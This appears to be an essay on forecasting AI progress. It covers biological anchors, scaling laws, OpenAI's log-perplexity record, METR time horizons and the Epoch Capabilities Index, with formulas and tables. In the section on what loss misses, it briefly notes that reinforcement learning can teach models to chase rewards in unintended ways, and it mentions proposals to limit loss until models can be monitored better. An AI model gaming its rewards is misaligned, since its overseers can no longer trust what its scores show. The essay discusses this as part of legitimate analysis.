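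Updating the inputs makes the forecast date much earlier. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. Crox reran it with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. But the threefold rate for algorithms is uncertain. The small-scale experiments described in the previous section found a 1.9-fold rate, which would reduce total growth from 10.7-fold to 6.8-fold and move the medium-horizon date from 2031 to 2033.

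Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values for growth rates, which made the output too confident. He was right, but she also needed a better central estimate, because modest error bars would have changed the forecast little. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, roughly half of the anchors' weight would fall before 2031. Giving that growth rate a 10% chance would raise her overall probability for that year only from 10% to about 14%, and giving it a 30% chance would raise it to 22%.

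### Does the brain say anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that a quantity measured in one puts no useful limit on the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would date human-level AI to the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also argued that the computing an AI needs depends on what its designers know. They might need a vast amount if they relied on blind search, as evolution did, and much less if they had a good theory of intelligence, so there is no fixed amount of computing whose date a trend line could predict.

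The essay opens with Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which it treats as a failed forecast of AI by about 2010. That is slightly unfair, because the book gave that date for a $10 million supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer. A $6 million cluster passed the book's target of 10¹³ operations per second by 2004. But Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because supercomputers reached that speed without producing human-level AI.

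Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set bounds on the date. He argued that if brute-force training with known methods would work by some year, a cleverer design could only make the date earlier.

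The comparison with electrical power is also imperfect, because engineers always had 20 watts available but lacked enough computing. Epoch AI notes that many successful AI methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to use them. Compute is therefore sensible to extrapolate, though this does not show that the brain gives the right target.

Yudkowsky's strongest reply is that if researchers are likely to find a cheaper design before brute force becomes affordable, a distribution centred on the brute-force date is systematically late. Cotra acknowledged that her model probably underestimated the chance of AI on longer horizons for this reason. Yet the model's probabilities were close to her personal ones in 2020, so in practice she was treating something like an upper bound as a central estimate.

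Later events support parts of both positions. Alexander argues that progress has mostly come from larger training runs and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. He adds that Yudkowsky was still right to expect AI before 2050, because either fast progress in deep learning or a new paradigm would have been enough. A rebuttal, *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, counts the rise of models that reason at length before answering as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Those models use more computation to answer each question, which Cotra's formula for training compute does not include.

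The rebuttal also objects to averaging the anchors. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, and the rebuttal takes this as a sign that the whole procedure no longer reflected reality. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel out and that using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The simplified calculation supports him on the median, since the medium-horizon anchor alone gives 2048, but the tails of the distribution still depend on the anchors that are hardest to defend.

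The lifetime anchor has already failed a partial test. At 10.7-fold annual growth, effective compute passed the anchor's median in 2024, but economic growth has not sped up tenfold. Cotra had given that anchor only 5% probability. The larger anchors remain untested, and even the arrival of transformative AI might not make clear which anchor was right. If it arrived in early 2031 and effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, the compute required would have been about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which matches the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms had improved only 1.9-fold a year, the requirement would have been about 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, close to the short-horizon anchor.

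## From training compute to model performance

The biological anchors required a guess about how much compute would produce a transformative AI. Scaling laws instead start from measurements of how a model's pretraining loss falls as its training compute grows. They are the best-tested link between computing and AI, although a forecaster still has to infer from the loss what a model can do.

### A power law with a floor

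The usual formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. If N is the number of parameters in a model and D the number of tokens it trains on, then

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. If a developer always splits compute between N and D in the best way, both fractions shrink at the same rate and the formula reduces to

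loss = E + k · C^(−a), where a = αβ/(α + β) ≈ 0.15.

Ten times as much compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.70. Here is what that buys, starting from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP:

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
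| 10 | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 4%, and each later one lowers it by less. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute, but this estimate is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.18, which reduces the required increase to about 50 times.

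An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), set out the idea but got an important detail wrong. In it, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues showed that loss followed power laws over many orders of magnitude. Their formula had no minimum loss, and it implied that ten times as much compute would cut the whole loss by 11%. They also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the budget, a model should be about 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed the advice. *Scaling Laws*, a set of notes on the subject, lists four models from 2020 and 2021 with between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

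Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Chinchilla, the model they trained to test this, outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same compute.

### Two kinds of extrapolation

A developer can use a scaling law to predict a large model's performance from small models built with the same data and methods, but forecasters of AI progress usually want to predict future models from past ones, which used different data and methods.

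Predicting a large model's performance from small ones has worked well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This is possible because the data, and therefore the floor, stay the same, small runs are cheap enough to repeat, and the developer can check the curve at intermediate sizes before paying for the large run. The prediction can still fail if the training recipe is less constant than it looks. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the 2020 error to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. The earlier experiments had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, which made training on more data look less useful than it was.

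When training recipes change, the forecaster needs a second trend for the improvement in methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) adds the date to Hoffmann's formula, so that the compute needed to reach a given loss falls each year. It estimates that this requirement halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the central estimate implies a 180-fold reduction in compute, with an interval from 20-fold to 4,000-fold. Even so, the study found that growth in compute contributed more than algorithms to the improvement in models between 2012 and 2023.

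The size of an algorithmic gain also depends on the amount of training compute at which it is measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The design might save 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and have the same effect as four times as much compute at 10²⁵ FLOP. If gains vary this way, there is no single yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates from small models, such as Patel and Han's, may be too low for large ones.

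### Why test scores are harder to predict

Loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, so it changes smoothly. Most benchmarks award a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, all of which must be correct, and the model's chance of getting each step right rises steadily:

| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
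| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On the benchmark, the ability seems to appear suddenly at about 80%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, found that many such apparent jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit. This finding helps a forecaster who can see the scores for single steps, but it helps less when the jump itself matters, since a program that is 80% correct usually doesn't run.

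Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because a model must assign the right option a higher probability than each wrong one, and better models may assign more probability to plausible wrong options too. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

Researchers have nonetheless made progress in predicting test scores. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses small models to predict the accuracy of two larger target models. The researchers trained the small models with 1% of the targets' compute, used them to predict the targets' loss on each task, and converted that loss into accuracy. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy for both targets. The predictions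 were less accurate on tests whose scores fluctuated during training.

Krajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics*, skipped the middle step and predicted accuracy from the training budget itself:

−log(accuracy) = k · C^(−a).

If accuracy is 50% now and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the left-hand side by 30%, accuracy rises to 62% after the first increase and 71% after the second. In their experiments, on models of up to 17 billion parameters, this method extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which errors in the first step carry over into the second.

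These successes all involved extrapolating from small models to large ones. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated across models from different developers. Its average error in forecasting performance at ten times as much compute was 6 percentage points on a large collection of tasks and 18 points on a single task, which is large enough to make a forecast for one particular skill nearly useless.

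After pretraining, developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to reason at length before it answers. This raises scores a great deal without changing the pretraining loss. It also makes scores depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use per question, which none of these formulas includes.

### OpenAI's loss record

The best public test of forecasting loss over time is the record OpenAI published in November 2026. It gives the loss, as log-perplexity, for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the later model behind the mathematical breakthroughs about 0.76. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

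Pachocki, who presented the record, did not name the third model. From the chart's labels, gw (2026) guesses in *gw's Shortform* that it was either GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, or an internal model from the same pretraining run.

In February 2026, a forecaster could have tried to predict that value from the earlier of Cotra and Denain's two trend lines, which falls by 0.022 a year. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a loss close to GPT-4's, so 0.90 is a reasonable starting point. Nine more months at the old rate gives 0.88 for November. The actual figure was 0.12 lower, a gap equal to more than five years of progress at that rate. Cotra and Denain's line for the months since February is about seven times as steep.

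How surprising this should have been depends on the error bars, and there are too few early data points to determine them. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives four more of the values, which are 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for o3. Fitting a straight line to those four, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gives a forecast of 0.84 for November 2026, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.96, so 0.76 is well inside. If we leave out GPT-3.5, the forecast becomes 0.88 and the interval 0.81 to 0.95, and 0.76 is well outside. Whether the result counts as a break from the trend therefore depends on whether we include a single model from 2022. Neither interval is very reliable, because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss and may share most of their pretraining, in which case there are fewer than six independent points.

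### What caused the drop?

If compute grows by a constant factor each year, scaling laws alone would predict that the loss above the floor shrinks at a constant yearly percentage, so it falls by a smaller amount each time. For the loss to fall faster, compute would have to grow faster than before or methods would have to improve faster.

OpenAI's explanation is mostly long-term research and investment in compute, which fits a fairly mundane story that gw calls the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. After solving its pretraining problems, the company could use the research and the much larger stock of chips it had accumulated in the meantime. The chip shortage that Transformer described fits this account of the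 flat years.

If that explanation is right, the steep fall in log-perplexity since February is partly OpenAI catching up, and a forecaster should not extend it for long. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76 in November 2026, it would reach the middle of that range in spring 2027 at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, in mid-2028 at the average rate since GPT-4 of about 0.04 a year, and in early 2030 at the old rate. The average rate seems the most defensible of the three if OpenAI was catching up, but it would be too slow if AI is now speeding up pretraining research. Pachocki says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, so a forecaster should keep some probability on the fast rate.

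The floor matters too, and for this sample of code nobody knows where it is. The table shows how much more compute each step would take if methods stayed the same and Hoffmann's exponent of 0.15 applied to OpenAI's code, which is a rough assumption:

| Floor | From 0.90 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 17 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 60 times | 40 times |

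A floor of zero is impossible in practice, because a model would have to predict every token of the code with certainty. If the floor is 0.6, the 2026 drop was an enormous advance, and the next step, though half the size, would require an advance almost as large. Pachocki similarly warns that progress in perplexity will appear to slow near the floor, while small improvements come to represent larger gains in intelligence.

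### Doubts about the measurement

The sample comes from one company's code, and OpenAI admits that it is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, because recent models train more heavily on code and so would improve faster on this sample than on other text. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

Ivanov provides some indirect evidence in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and found that the three measures were strongly correlated. Using one in place of another barely changed how well loss predicted capability. This makes Ord's explanation less likely in general, but doesn't settle whether it holds for OpenAI's models, which were not among the 19. OpenAI could settle that by publishing the same curve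 for ordinary prose.

OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If they contained 5% more code on average, for example, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. An uncorrected change of this kind would exaggerate both the apparent stagnation after 2023 and the later acceleration, but it would not create the drop during 2026 unless the tokeniser had changed again.

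Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested a remedy, which is to report bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token).

A loss of 0.82 with four bytes per token equals 0.30 bits per byte, whatever tokeniser the developer uses. Microsoft has already made one direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample with OpenAI's tokeniser. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

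According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan cautioned when he published the curve in December 2026 that, without a shared sample, two companies' curves can be compared only in shape.

### The progress that loss does not capture

Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much stronger without changing its pretraining loss. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

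| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. The effect was smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

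Training compute is an imperfect guide to model performance. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and many used far less. Grok 4, released in 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Kaplan's other objections concern Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan argues that such a limit would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. Developers could also game the limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, however capable it is. Gaming is less of a concern for forecasters while no limit is tied to loss, but if one came into force,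 the past relation between loss and ability might stop holding.

Pachocki himself lists reasoning among the advances that perplexity misses, so the disagreement is about how much this matters. Ivanov estimated this by fitting the capability scores of his 19 models as a linear function of their base models' loss and their release dates. The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss.

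A forecast that goes from compute to loss to capability needs a separate term for that half. For open models, Ivanov's 6.9 points a year is a sensible starting value, but the data cover only 18 months, from January 2025 to July 2026, when reasoning methods were new and improving quickly. It may not apply to the leading closed models either. OpenAI gained about three times as much at constant loss between GPT-4o and o3, which were less than a year apart.

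## Extrapolating AI capability scores

About half of the recent progress in open models came without any fall in pretraining loss, so many forecasters extrapolate test scores directly, without using compute or loss. Capability has no natural unit like dollars per transistor, so researchers have to construct one before they can extrapolate.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

Most benchmark scores are the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so they cannot exceed 100%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 88%. A straight line through the two scores would pass 100% about a month later. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three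 years, after which the best models all score near the maximum.

Percentage scores also hide differences in ability when a test is much too hard or much too easy, because models of very different ability all score near zero or near 100%. An S-shaped curve accounts for this flattening but does not measure progress beyond the test's range. Scores on a harder replacement test are not comparable with the old ones, so tracking a long trend requires a scale that covers many tests.

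### METR's time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if it has no reliable times.
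2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β). METR estimated h at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With an illustrative β of 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

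| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The horizon at 80% reliability is then 1.2 hours. If β were 1, it would be 3 hours, although the 50% horizon would not change.

METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, as one would with chip prices.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than the human contractors. A two-hour horizon means even odds on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The human times come from people new to a project, and an employee who knows the code would often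 be faster.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of the models that took it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula, which comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

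C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. METR's curve has the same form, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty, but METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks and gives each model its own slope.

Two tests with a slope of 3, one with difficulty 1 and the other with difficulty 2.5, show how the method joins benchmarks together:

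| Capability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 99.9% | 95% |

The easier test separates the first two models, and the harder one separates the last two. Scores from models evaluated on both tests determine how much harder one test is than the other. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

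The data determine capabilities and difficulties only relative to each other. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The original paper sets the scale by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

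A single number cannot describe every ability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the formula overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them so far.

### The trends so far

According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. Progress since 2024 has been faster. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the newer data, estimates a doubling time of about four months. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which is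 a doubling about every three and a half months.

Growth in ECI scores has sped up too. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models that reason at length before answering, and another to earlier record-setting models that do not. The first line rises by 14 points a year and the second by 6.

Ho and colleagues provide a way to compare the two measures. They found that capability on their original scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), with

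horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, so a gain of 14 ECI points equals about 0.59 units and multiplies the time horizon by 8.8. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's recent rate. At six points a year, it doubles every nine months.

At the end of August 2026, growth in the ECI appeared to be slowing. The best public score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, from June, about 2.5 points below the trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November put its score at a record 174. Epoch AI's earlier trend gave about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.4 to 173.9. The record is about five months ahead of the trend and at the upper edge of the interval. Even if the old trend still held, about one result in twenty would be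 this high.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence included unreleased models. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could instead reflect a single jump in early 2026, with no change in the underlying rate.

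### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A faster trend after 2024 could be an artefact of one measure or one choice of curve. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested this with four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test. It fitted eight curves to each, where y is the score and t the time in years:

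| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break at an estimated date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

For METR's metric, y is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a single line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that the horizon's growth rate keeps rising.

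Curves with more parameters almost always fit past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they forecast. It used hindcasting with an expanding window, in which it fitted each curve to the early data, predicted all the later scores, then added one observation and repeated. The first ECI forecasts used data up to June 2024. The main criterion was the typical error up to six months ahead. Epoch AI chose this horizon beforehand because it was long enough to count as forecasting and short enough for a record of about three years.

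Frequent releases can make progress look faster, because each new model is another chance to set a record. Epoch AI therefore repeated the test with four versions of each dataset, including one with a value filled in for every day between records. It also removed observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

On three of the four metrics, the reasoning split forecast better than the single line and all the other models, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't show how fast progress is now. The single line forecast best on WeirdML V2, possibly because developers have not focused their training on working under the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools. The benchmark also has only about a year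 of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect.

The winning curve relies on hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have fitted a line to models that did not exist. The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the horizon's to October 2024. Developers changed several things in those months, including how much reinforcement learning they used and how much computing power models could use for each answer. In its September update, Epoch AI classed every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, which makes its split between reasoning and other models hard to distinguish from a split by release date.

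Epoch AI adds that its three accelerating metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics. These fields are easy targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Naam reports that the length of real tasks that AI could handle at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

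### A scale that can stretch

A FLOP in 1993 is the same as a FLOP today, but equal proportional gains on METR's time scale may represent different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

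The conversion formula above gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 (December 2024) a horizon of about 46 minutes. The leading models therefore crossed the flat stretch between those dates, and the horizon probably overstates their progress in that period. Growth since then has been on the harder part of the scale, so this flaw does not explain the recent acceleration.

A different problem with the ECI is that old scores change when new models are tested, unlike the price of a 2013 chip. In an earlier snapshot, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, with more data, their scores were 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. These changes are small compared with a year's progress.

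Both series also follow the frontier, the best result so far, which can only rise because weaker models don't affect it. Measurement error biases the frontier upward, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five equally capable models each had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would exceed their true level by 2.3 points on average, or two months of progress. The errors in the ECI are partly shared between models, which reduces this bias.

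### How modelling choices move the horizon

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in February, and at one doubling every four months, the frontier would pass 16 hours less than two months later. METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so very few were hard enough to show where the best models begin to fail.

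When the data thin out, the fitting method matters more. Alexander Barry examined this in a March 2026 study for METR (2026):

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Using only unpublished tasks | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
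| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0% to 60% plausible |
| A fitting mistake that METR corrected in March | Up to 20% lower |

The shape of the curve matters because the logistic predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point towards longer tasks. Barry demonstrated this by recalculating as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. This better record lowered its estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost doubled its 80% horizon. In tests on unseen groups of tasks, giving all models the same slope predicted success best.

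Errors in human times bias results in a similar direction. About 80% of single attempts by contractors fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those where someone happened to be slow, so they are probably easier than they look.

Most of these corrections lower the recent estimates, but they have a limited effect on a forecast. If a model's true horizon is 35% below the estimate, the chart puts the model about two and a half months too far ahead, assuming that horizons double every four months. Errors also affect the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the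 human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better contractors. If METR did, its recorded times for those tasks are too short, and true horizons have grown faster than the chart suggests.

Even a reliable estimate of the past growth rate doesn't determine future growth. The reanalysis that found a four-month doubling time also fitted four different curves to METR's data equally well, and their forecasts differ widely. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a line or a hyperbola did, and because the data showed no sign of levelling off.

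### When the test itself changes

METR replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one in 2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the seven systems in its audit that had results on both sets. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Each doubling on the old set thus corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 5.8 months without any change in the models. Joining old values for early models to new values for later ones therefore shows an acceleration that partly comes from the switch. However, seven systems is a small sample, and the interval almost includes a slope of 1, at which both sets would give the same doubling time.

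METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results and, in its full title, also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR needed such tasks to learn about research skills that automatic scoring misses, but they make the new series less comparable with the old one.

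Costa's audit found another gap in the data, which affects forecasts that combine training compute with capability scores. Of 62 AI systems released up to August 2026, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. Most developers of closed models no longer disclose compute, and none of the open models in the sample had a METR horizon. Seven systems are too few to establish how much a tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon, especially since algorithms and data improved at the same time. Costa chose the systems for the audit rather than at random, so these proportions apply only to his sample.

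The evidence also comes from few sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. Because those 52 share tasks and scoring rules, a flaw in METR's method would affect all of them.

### What carries over from hardware

The random walk with drift works on the ECI with little modification. The ECI is already roughly linear in time, so the forecaster uses the score itself instead of a logarithm. New records arrive at irregular intervals, so each change has to be scaled by the time since the previous record. Applied to Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models, the method gives this forecast for 9 November 2026:

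1. The best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026, which is 25.8 points in 1.74 years, or a drift of 14.9 points a year.
2. The scatter of the 12 changes around that drift gives a volatility of about 4.6 points for a one-year change.
3. The forecast date is 0.42 years after the last record, so the median is 162.5 + 0.42 × 14.9 = 168.7.
4. A = 0.42 + 0.42²/1.74 = 0.52, and the standard deviation of the error is 4.6 × √0.52 = 3.3.
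5. With 11 degrees of freedom, the 90% interval is 168.7 ± 1.80 × 3.3, or about 163 to 175.

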